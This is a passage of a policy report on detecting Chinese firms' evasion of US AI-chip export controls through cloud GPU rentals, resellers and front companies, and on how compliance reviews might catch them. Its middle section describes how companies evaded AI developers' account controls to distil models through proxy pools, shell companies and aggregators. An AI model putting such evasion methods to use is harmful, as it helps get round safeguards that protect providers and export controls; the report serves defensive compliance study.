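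Even a complete customer list can mislead. The Singapore reseller would honestly list the front company as a local drug discovery firm using 512 GPUs, and the totals would add up, so somebody has to examine the customers themselves. An auditor that picked three of the reseller's dozen customers at random would have a 25% chance of including the front company. An auditor that started with the largest customer would probably examine the front company first, because it uses a quarter of the reseller's chips.

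A reseller's signed promise that it has no restricted customers is the cheapest protection for the provider and also the weakest. The provider can rely on the promise while nothing looks wrong, but once it has seen a red flag, it must inquire despite the promise.

### Nvidia's limit and its sellers' ban

Chip sellers can set stricter conditions than the law does, and Nvidia reportedly did so in November 2026. On November 7, twelve days before the new rule took effect, Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, instead describes the limit as a refusal to sell to customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

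The two versions can lead to opposite results. Suppose a neocloud rents 4,000 new GPUs to Chinese customers at $4 an hour and 6,000 older ones to everyone else at $2. The Chinese customers use 40% of its GPUs but provide 57% of its revenue, so the neocloud meets the limit in Stan's version but breaks it in Udinmwen's.

Nvidia's limit is a percentage, while the legal threshold is a fixed amount of computing power. A neocloud with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to a single Chinese company and stay within Nvidia's limit, although that is nearly 15 times the computing power at which it needs a license. A neocloud with 100 B200s that rents 60 to a Chinese company breaks Nvidia's limit but stays far below the legal threshold.

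Companies that sell Nvidia's chips then told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the resulting capacity went to Chinese companies, Stan wrote on November 26, citing a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. This condition would rule out even the small rentals that remain legal. But if it covers only the newly bought GPUs, a neocloud could still serve Chinese customers from its older machines.

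A chip seller can refuse a neocloud's next order, or demand a customer list before accepting it, without proving what the neocloud knew. Pleading ignorance therefore does little to help the neocloud once the seller has found a Chinese user. Until then, the ban gives the neocloud a strong reason not to look, because it could lose its whole supply of new chips if it discovered one Chinese end user behind a reseller. A seller could reduce that incentive by promising to keep supplying neoclouds that find, report and cut off such users themselves.

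The market is also pushing neoclouds to accept whoever will pay. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, many originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, have come up for sale since the rule took effect, and that B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month. A neocloud with idle machines and loan payments due may welcome a new reseller in Singapore. It records the reseller's business as non-Chinese revenue unless someone asks who the reseller's customers are.

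## What has the resale of AI model accounts shown about detection?

AI developers sell access to their finished models through online accounts. US developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve customers in China, and a busy trade in resold access has developed as a result. The developers have published how they found parts of this trade, with numbers. No GPU provider is known to have published anything comparable, so model accounts are the closest available evidence on whether a provider can tell that someone other than the account holder is using an account.

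The product is different, though, because the customer sends text to a model on the provider's computers and gets text back. One request and its reply are called an exchange. Companies usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests automatically. The software sends an API key to identify itself. This string of characters works like a password, so anyone with the key can use the account.

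Chinese AI developers want the models' replies largely for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about competitors who distill them covertly and at scale.

### What Anthropic found by February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy from the company's Claude models. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary paying customer could easily reach.

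Most of the evidence came from comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless by itself, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to it and other models from large pools of accounts. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder for Anthropic to see that the accounts were connected.

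After finding suspicious groups of accounts, Anthropic used internet addresses, shared infrastructure and metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) to identify who was using them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the traffic also matched the company's published product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it did not publish the underlying records.

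Anthropic gave no start or end date for any of the campaigns. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The detection is good evidence that a provider can find such a campaign, but it doesn't show how long the search took.

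### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them. It also gave enough detail to estimate how heavily four of them used each account.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Approximate use per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
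| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Up to 860 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in a ten-day sample | 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not published | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in a ten-day sample | 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | 13 |

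The figures in the last column are rough. Zhipu's, for example, assumes that all 770,609 exchanges Anthropic counted in one extraction process went through the 273 accounts. But the differences are large enough to affect detection. A cap on daily use would have caught Alibaba's accounts long before Moonshot's, which individually looked like those of light users.

Moonshot's requests also looked genuine because many came from real customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own Kimi model. One of those customers was analyzing surveillance footage from Chengdu, and Anthropic judged that the person was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Anthropic could learn about this customer only from the content of the requests, because no account record mentioned the person.

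Alibaba's case shows that bans can achieve little when accounts are cheap. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a network before it acts, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

The totals of 16 million exchanges in February and about 190 million in September count only what Anthropic detected, so the rise is not a measure of growth. The September total also covers more companies, and Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

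The other two companies used methods that would be hard to detect by reviewing accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, so it needed no account to get those transcripts. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred from this that the service was meant to collect exchanges for training. The shell company is the closest parallel to a front company that rents GPUs, but Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the link to MiniMax.

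### What OpenAI and the US government added

OpenAI described similar problems in a February 12, 2026 letter to the House select committee on China (Mahmood, 2026). According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI's blocking had not eliminated distillation, and accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers, which pass requests along and can hide their origin. OpenAI also pointed to networks of "unauthorized resellers".

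The White House took up the issue on April 23, 2026, the day Axios published *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Its plans included sharing information about such campaigns with US AI companies, ASIS International reports. Lawfare doubted that the White House memo would worry Chinese developers. It also mentioned a Google case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. At their peak, Alibaba's accounts would have produced that many in about 50 minutes. Providers may therefore be able to detect quite small campaigns, at least when the requests resemble each other.

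The fullest official account is a September 2026 advisory in which three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of distillation going back to at least late 2024. Some of the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, a form of lending. Others went through aggregators, which offer many models under one account and remove information about the user before forwarding a request. An aggregator separates the records in the same way as a neocloud that rents from a larger provider.

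The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, use that is heavy for the subscription's intended purpose, and volumes typical of a large business. They also recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because the Chinese companies spread their requests so that no single firm would see the whole campaign.

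The advisory is weaker on dates. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US claims as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

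Comparing the advisory with Anthropic's reports gives a rare hint of what detection can miss. The agencies write that StepFun, a developer in Shanghai, copied from four Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic did not name StepFun in its February or September findings. It may have missed the activity, or known about it but lacked the confidence to name the company.

### What identity checks changed

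In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organization must present a government identity document from a country OpenAI serves, and each document can verify only one organization every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates.

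Neither company has published the number of resold accounts before and after its change, so outsiders can't measure the effect. Resale clearly continued. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5, a model released long after OpenAI's verification began. This doesn't prove that anyone fooled the check, because the output could have come from consumer subscriptions, another company's cloud, or purchased transcripts.

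OpenAI's check should at least make accounts more expensive to produce in bulk. One document can verify about four organizations a year, so a network that wanted 20,000 verified organizations within a year would need about 5,000 people's documents. But a customer that has passed the check can still give its API key to someone else. OpenAI then knows who holds the account but may not know who is using it, as can happen to a GPU provider with a well-documented account holder.

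Anthropic's ownership rule works mainly on companies that admit who owns them or can't hide it. The proxy services opened accounts under false identities, so Anthropic would never have asked who owned their customers. The rule may still have turned away many companies in places like Singapore that disclosed their Chinese owners, but reports about fraud would not show this.

Anthropic has also added checks after signup. When its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to prove their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. This is the closest published example of a triggered review. The results would be useful to cloud providers, but Anthropic hasn't said how many users it challenged, how many failed, or how many turned out to be legitimate.

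### A large reduction that did not depend on finding accounts

The best result so far came from a change in the product. Claude works through a problem in text before it answers, and Anthropic now limits what users can see of this reasoning, which is especially valuable for training another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that its new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning, which is an equivalent range.

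The side effects seem to be small. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's classifiers, which separate suspicious requests from normal ones, could block benign requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Some software developers also had to update their products.

These figures are little help in judging how well resale is detected. A proxy service may have as many accounts and customers as before, even if each account yields less useful training data. Someone who only wants Claude to write a program can still buy access from a reseller. GPU providers have no obvious equivalent, because holding back part of what a chip computes would make it less useful to every customer.

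### Finding resellers from the outside

Researchers without access to any provider's records have also found resellers, by searching for their buyers' public code. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences. The researchers identified 92 projects that used AI models through an API, and 21 of these connected to at least one "shadow API", an unofficial service that resells access and bypasses regional restrictions. They then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for other projects that used these services' internet addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services.

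The researchers identified 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Eleven used the same family of open-source software for managing API keys and forwarding requests. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

So at least part of the trade operates openly. *The Information's How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* provides further, though limited, evidence of this. It cites one occupant of a Beijing office building, who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

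However, resellers may not be supplying the models they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections sold by three of the services, using questions whose answers help to identify the underlying model, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Some buyers were probably getting a cheaper model under a famous name, so the number of resellers overstates how much restricted access they provide.

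Like the Reuters search through Chinese tenders, this method largely misses private companies, which have little reason to publish their code. The search also identified services but not the accounts they used to reach the models. A model provider could try to find such an account by buying access from a reseller, sending a distinctive request, and seeing which account it arrived through.

### Microsoft's case on stolen accounts

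The best-documented takeover involves customers who ran OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The group altered the services it had gotten into and resold access to them, with instructions for making prohibited content such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Its amended complaint named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

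The group got in with customers' stolen API keys. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft traced the keys to public websites, where someone had collected them, but Security Affairs wrote that the method of theft was unknown. If ITPro is right, the weak point was how customers stored their keys.

Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using the keys to generate illicit content. There is no public information on how long the group had been using them by then. In a separate case, Anthropic found that hackers had used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations.

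Microsoft's discovery depended on what the thieves produced. A filter for prohibited images would not detect someone training an ordinary language model on stolen GPU time, so a GPU provider would have to rely on the customer's complaint about the bill or on a change in how the account was used.

### How much carries over to GPU accounts

Model providers process every request themselves, and much of their best evidence comes from reading those requests. A GPU provider normally sees nothing comparable to repeated prompts or attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. But it can observe shared payment methods, shared internet addresses and coordinated timing without looking at the customer's work.

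Even those signals are more useful when there are thousands of accounts to compare. Suppose each account has a 1% chance per day of revealing its real user, for example through a reused payment card. In a pool of 5,000 accounts, about 50 would do so each day, and any one of them might expose many others. A single GPU account with the same daily risk would have a 26% chance of revealing its user within a month and a 97% chance within a year. This example uses invented figures and assumes that each day is independent, but it shows why Anthropic's success with large pools doesn't imply similar success against one careful front company.

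GPU providers have an advantage too. A developer can easily spread text requests over thousands of accounts, but training a large model requires many chips linked together. If the invented front company split its 512 GPUs across 64 accounts with eight each, its training run would be much slower. A provider may also have few enough large contracts for a person to examine each one, which would be impractical with Anthropic's millions of exchanges a day.

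The most important difference is who holds the accounts. The proxy services that Anthropic caught mostly used false identities and stolen or fake payment cards, so those accounts had never been properly verified. Asking for an identity document is a sensible response to that, but a real company in Singapore that rents out its spare GPUs would pass the same check.

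## What could a scheduled review find?

A scheduled review rechecks a customer at fixed intervals, even if nothing about the account looks unusual. It can catch changes since signup and evidence that became public later. By then the provider also knows how much computing power each customer actually uses, so it can focus on the heaviest users.

A thorough review would have seven steps: collecting fresh documents, screening names against the lists again, searching company registers, getting a declaration of end users, sampling a reseller's customers, searching public tenders and websites, and visiting the customer. The summary of the November 2026 rule by BIS requires robust due diligence but sets no interval for repeating it.

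### Which questions to ask

The closest thing to an official question list is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025). Most of its 11 red flags concern companies that buy chips, and only the last mentions users of a cloud service. Many of the others work for cloud customers with some adaptation.

| BIS red flag | Use in reviewing a cloud customer |
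|---|---|
| 1. The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Weak, because this is true of most AI startups |
| 2. Its chip imports rose sharply after that date | Weak, because the AI boom began at about the same time |
| 3. It gives a home address but orders too much for personal use | Fits |
| 4. It has little online presence, or its website differs between languages | Fits |
| 5. The installation address is unknown, or the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is | The first half doesn't fit, because the chips stay where they are. The second half is the most important question of all |
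| 6. The recipient is in a business, such as freight forwarding, that doesn't normally need many advanced chips | Fits if the reviewer asks it about the account holder |
| 7. Its address matches or resembles that of a listed party | Fits |
| 8. The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Fits, though many small companies use virtual offices |
| 9. The buyer's address is in a country where the chips need a license | Fits, but a front company will have an address elsewhere |
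| 10. The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Fits only neoclouds and resellers with their own data centers |
| 11. A cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Fits resellers and neoclouds |

### Fresh documents and new list searches

The reviewer asks for a current registration certificate, an ownership chart, the directors' names, recent accounts and the number of employees, and compares them with what the account holder provided at signup. This comparison works well for detecting a change of owner. If a Shenzhen company has bought the account holder since signup, the holder is now a restricted user.

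A company's financial accounts can also expose it as a front. In the earlier example, the Shenzhen developer paid the nine-person drug discovery company about $1.11 million a month. Accurate accounts would show more than $13 million a year in income unrelated to drug discovery. But companies usually file accounts months after the year ends, so a short arrangement could be over before anyone sees them.

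A request for documents can also reveal a takeover, if it reaches the real account holder. The reviewer should use the contact details in the company register or the original signup file, because an intruder may have changed the details listed in the account.

Screening customers' names against the lists again is the cheapest step. Software can do it every day, so there is no reason to wait for a yearly review. A provider that last screened its customers in October 2026 would have missed Megaspeed and Apex, which were added to the Entity List on November 23.

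However, list searches find only listed names. Kenyon (2026) writes in *For Compliance Teams* that most analysts do a simple list search, and that compliance teams sometimes assume a US-based customer is safe.

### Company registers and two companies in California

The CBS News investigation *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on November 25, 2026, shows how much a search of company records can add. According to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public data to trace smuggling and sanctions violations, examined the records for CBS.

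The first company, RiCloud AI, is a data center business in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. ChinaTechNews's summary, *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated and later gained preferred status, which brings priority access to advanced chips. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about its background checks. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing, and selling chips to a California company for use in the United States is not an export.

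RiCloud would not appear in a search of the Entity List, and its address is in California. US state registers generally don't list shareholders, so a reviewer would more likely find the owner in Yuxing's stock exchange filings. This is an easy case because those filings are public.

CBS also looked at a RiCloud customer, Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer with a 2025 net income of $609,000. The company agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million, nearly 200 times its annual profit. At the usual eight GPUs per server, it would have 2,400 chips, while 334 of the older and less powerful B200s are enough to exceed the November threshold.

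Agencia, a whisky importer with 2,400 GPUs, fits the sixth red flag well, and a reviewer should ask who will use the GPUs. Agencia described its move into data centers as part of a search for opportunities outside whisky. Companies do change businesses, and Datasection, which supplied Tencent, used to sell marketing services. According to the same summary, Agencia made its data center commitments after Yuxing's chairman also became Agencia's chairman, so RiCloud's word about this customer would not be independent evidence.

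The second company is Aivres, the server maker that supplied Indosat and Megaspeed. It changed its name from Inspur, which it shared with its Chinese parent, after the US listed the parent. It kept the same offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Searching the list for "Aivres" finds nothing, but searching for its former name would have led to the parent. None of the 11 red flags covers former names, so a reviewer should add a question about them.

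A register search can't show what a company does with its chips. IANS reports that Aivres's servers went on from Southeast Asia to China, while ChinaTechNews reports that they went to Megaspeed and Aolani, which serve Alibaba and ByteDance from Malaysia. The first account describes smuggling and the second remote access, but the ownership records would be the same in either case.

Not every Chinese stake in a company amounts to control. CBS News' December 4 follow-up, *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military*, reported that an important Nvidia partner in Southeast Asia is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. As with any partial stake, the next step is to ask about the company's customers.

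Registers are most useful against front companies with an ownership link and against lending to affiliates, because they show which affiliates exist. They show almost nothing about an independent company that sells its spare GPU time.

### Asking who the end users are

A declaration of end users is the first step aimed directly at resale and lending. The account holder signs a list of everyone outside the company who uses the chips, giving each user's headquarters, ultimate parent and approximate share of the computing power. An honest company that didn't know it needed permission may admit the arrangement. A dishonest one will lie, but the false declaration may later help prove that it knew what it was doing.

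Bureau of Industry and Security guidance suggests that cloud providers attest that they are not giving companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to advanced chips for training AI models. A reseller could sign this truthfully while serving the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, because the subsidiary is headquartered in Singapore. It could also sign truthfully if a Shenzhen company used the chips only to run finished models. The November 2026 rule covers both cases above its threshold, so a provider still using the 2025 wording should update it.

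The reviewer then checks some of the reseller's customers instead of relying on its list. The Singapore reseller in the earlier example had 12 customers. If the provider picks three at random each quarter, it has a 44% chance of picking the front company within six months. If it never picks the same customer twice in a year, that chance rises to 50%, and it checks all 12 within the year.

Sampling can expose a front company or an undeclared second reseller, but only if the reviewer can see the customer's file and recognizes what is wrong with it.

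### Public tenders and websites

A Chinese public buyer may publish details of a purchase that its supplier would prefer to keep private. In 2024, a notice from Shenzhen University named both AWS and the intermediary, Yunda. A provider can search such notices, in Chinese and English, for its own name and those of its resellers and their largest customers.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* shows what such a search can find and what it can easily miss. In contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, the group found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often hidden in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products often sold them. In one case, a state-owned research institute bought four A100s for a "refined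 communications management platform". A reviewer who reads only the titles of notices would probably miss a purchase like that.

These were purchases of hardware in China, so they don't show how often cloud rentals appear in tenders. A rental would be at least as easy to hide in a mixed order, because the notice may describe it as a software service or technical support.

The Wire China found that some official procurement data also conceals the buyer's name, which it says generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organization. Tender searches may therefore be least likely to find the military and intelligence users that the US government most wants to exclude.

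*Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. The projects and equipment agreements were worth over $3.2 billion, but that total combines plans, signed contracts and finished installations. Finding a customer in a plan gives a reviewer reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone used a chip.

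Other government filings can also help. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) reports that Aperia, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, bought servers that Chinese filings later linked to a Shanghai AI company. Bloomberg, which first reported the story, did not say how the servers got there. A review of Aperia's own documents might have missed the link, because the useful record was on the recipient's side.

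A customer's website can reveal resale directly if it advertises GPU time, and it sometimes shows undeclared business relationships. Deutscher gives the example of Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a Californian businessman whom US authorities have charged with smuggling GPUs to China. Its website described it as an authorized reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner. 2CRSi has said it received a subpoena about a client it had reported to the authorities.

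### Visiting the customer

When a chip maker sells to a data center, the Bureau of Industry and Security recommends a site visit or an independent audit to confirm that the building can run the servers. A cloud provider already knows where its servers are, so it should visit the customer's office instead. At the front company, a reviewer could find nine employees and no drug research, which would cast doubt on its stated business. A visit would probably not expose an ordinary company that resells its spare capacity, because its staff and products are real.

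For a neocloud, the reviewer also needs to see the data center and compare its machines with the customer list. The guidance recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 758 GPUs that exceed the November threshold need only about 1 megawatt before cooling. A provider that visits only sites above 10 megawatts could miss a smaller one that supplies a Chinese company with several times the permitted amount.

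### How often would a review have to happen?

A review also has to take place while the arrangement is running. Suppose a hidden arrangement lasts six months and starts on a random date, and a single review has a 30% chance of recognizing it. There is no published measurement of the 30%.

A yearly review has a 50% chance of falling within the six months and a 30% chance of detection if it does, so the overall chance of detection is 15%. Quarterly reviews give two opportunities and monthly reviews give six. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviews succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 51% for quarterly reviews and 88% for monthly ones.

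The results of successive reviews are unlikely to be independent. The front company's local founder owns all its shares in both January and February. Each time, its registration is valid, its name is on no list, and its signed declaration contains the same lie. A reviewer may also be less inclined to question a file that a colleague approved last month. In the extreme case, 30% of arrangements have papers that reveal them at the first review, and the other 70% pass every time.

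The truth is probably in between, because some evidence appears only later, such as a tender notice or a new set of accounts. The middle column below assumes that half of all arrangements have flawless papers and that each review has a 60% chance of recognizing each of the others, so the average chance per review is still 30%.

| Interval | Independent reviews | Half have flawless papers | Same result every time |
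|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Quarterly | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| Monthly | 88% | 50% | 30% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews helps in all three cases because it ensures a review during the six months. Moving from quarterly to monthly helps much less unless the reviews are independent. A predictable date makes yearly reviews even less effective, since a customer that starts the day after one review can finish six months before the next.

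If the arrangement runs 500 GPUs (again an assumed number) around the clock, it uses about 2.2 million GPU-hours in six months. That is nearly 80% of what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, though DeepSeek used a different chip.

Even a successful review prevents only part of an arrangement's computing use. If every review gives the same result and access ends on the day of discovery, the average arrangement uses about 2.0 million GPU-hours under yearly reviews, 1.7 million under quarterly reviews and 1.6 million under monthly ones. If the results of monthly reviews were independent of each other, the average would be 0.9 million.

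### What reviews cost

Public information on costs is scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends visits and audits but doesn't estimate their cost. The CBS investigation used dozens of corporate filings as well as court records, which suggests that searching even a few companies in depth takes far longer than a list search.

As a rough assumption, a review takes 20 hours at $100 an hour and so costs $2,000. A customer renting 500 GPUs at $2 an hour each pays about $8.8 million a year, so monthly reviews would cost the provider less than 0.3% of that revenue. A customer with one eight-GPU server pays about $140,000 a year, and monthly reviews would cost 17% of that. A provider can therefore afford to review its large customers often but has to rely mainly on automated checks for small ones.

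Reviewing large customers less often but more thoroughly may work better. Suppose doubling the time spent on each review, for example by examining the customer's contracts and incoming payments, raised the chance of recognizing an arrangement from 30% to 60%. If repeat reviews of the same papers always give the same result, four of these longer reviews a year would detect 60% of six-month arrangements and cost $16,000 per customer, while twelve ordinary reviews would detect 30% and cost $24,000.

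## What could a review triggered by behaviour find?

A triggered review starts when a customer's behavior or circumstances change, so it can begin within minutes of a theft, whereas a yearly review may come months after the misuse has ended. A thief who takes over an account almost always causes such a change, but a front company that has served the same restricted user since its first day may never trigger a review.

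### What a provider can see without reading customer data

A provider runs the login system, sends the bills and operates the machines, so it can learn a lot about an account without opening any of the customer's files. Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta (2014), in *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates*, used only billing data to look for unwanted activity such as Bitcoin mining. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (2018) describes an early warning system for an online service with hundreds of millions of users. The system used only login data to predict, up to a month ahead, which accounts the service would flag as suspicious.

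A GPU provider can watch for the following signals, all of which also have ordinary causes.

| Signal | What it might mean | Innocent event that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Logins from a new country or network | Stolen credentials, or a new outside user | Business travel, a new office or a company VPN |
| New administrators or keys | Access for a buyer or borrower, or an intruder's way back in | Hiring, a new contractor or routine replacement of keys |
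| A new payment method or payer | A sold account, or a restricted user funding the work | A merger, an expired card or a switch to a reseller |
| A jump in GPU use, or a request for a higher limit | Theft, or capacity for somebody else | A new training run or a product launch |
| A device, card or network shared with another account | One user behind several customers | A consultant who works for both, or a shared office |
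| A large data transfer to a new destination | Delivery of a trained model to its real owner | A backup, or a move to another cloud |

A single signal, such as a data transfer, may prove little. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. If a customer sends that much data to a storage service in Singapore, the provider sees the amount, the time and the destination, but not whether the file is a finished model on its way to Shenzhen or an ordinary backup.

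Login times and internet addresses can be personal data about engineers, so a provider should collect only the data necessary for these checks and delete it after a fixed period.

In *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) attributed 38% of their system's false alarms to travel, 31% to automated software and 21% to administrators working late. But they generated all 8,500 records artificially, so the percentages partly reflect their assumptions about how customers behave.

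Most alerts in a study of real customers were harmless. In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) collected 60 days of AWS activity logs from five organizations. They trained a model on most of the period and tested it on roughly the last three days. The model raised 1,066 alerts, each covering a group of related events. A security expert judged 942 of them harmless, 114 low-risk and 10 more serious. A simpler system based on fixed rules did worse, with 3,358 alerts and one case of medium risk. Nobody examined the events that neither system flagged, so the study doesn't show how much misuse the model missed.

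### Takeover breaks an established pattern

An intruder has the right password but rarely has the same device, location and habits as the real user. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe how the security company CrowdStrike looks for people who misuse its products through customers' accounts. The system scores how normal a browser or device is for a given user with this formula:

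(n + α) / (N + 1)

N is the number of times the system has recorded the user, and n is how many of those involved the same browser or device. The correction α, between 0 and 1, keeps the score for a new browser or device above zero. An engineer with 999 recorded sessions, all in Chrome, scores almost 1 for another session in Chrome and almost 0 for a first session in Firefox.

Unusual behaviour can be legitimate, such as the use of a rare company VPN, so Drew and colleagues combine the scores with experts' ratings of which facts are suspicious. When they ranked past events from most to least unusual, the top 2.5% contained about 40% of the known abuse and the top 20% contained all of it. The complete system increased coverage of known abuse by 35% compared with CrowdStrike's earlier rules and cut monthly alerts by 30%. These results cover only abuse CrowdStrike already knew about, including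 some cases its own staff had staged.

Cloud providers have caught takeovers this way. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. Intruders used stolen credentials to log in from unfamiliar networks and locations, and made requests that were unusual for the accounts. Their cryptocurrency miners were running within 10 minutes. Some of the machine groups they set up used GPUs and could grow from 20 machines to 999. AWS engineers first recognized the campaign when they saw the same techniques in several customers' accounts. AWS, which sells the detection service involved, gave no figures for false alarms or for accounts it missed.

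Microsoft tracked a similar campaign from June 2025. *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025) reports that an intruder used a stolen account to request a higher limit of 960 processor cores, and that a guest user added during the attack made its own request. The stolen account's machines ran for less than three hours, but the guest's ran for a full day. A reviewer who finds a stolen account should therefore also check every user it added. Staff dismissed some alerts in this campaign as false positives because the traffic came from Microsoft's own cloud.

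Microsoft has also written that cryptocurrency mining in a hijacked account is harder to identify than abuse of free trials, because the intruder uses a legitimate user's account. A restricted user training a language model would be even harder to identify, because training involves no connections to known mining addresses and looks like an ordinary customer's work.

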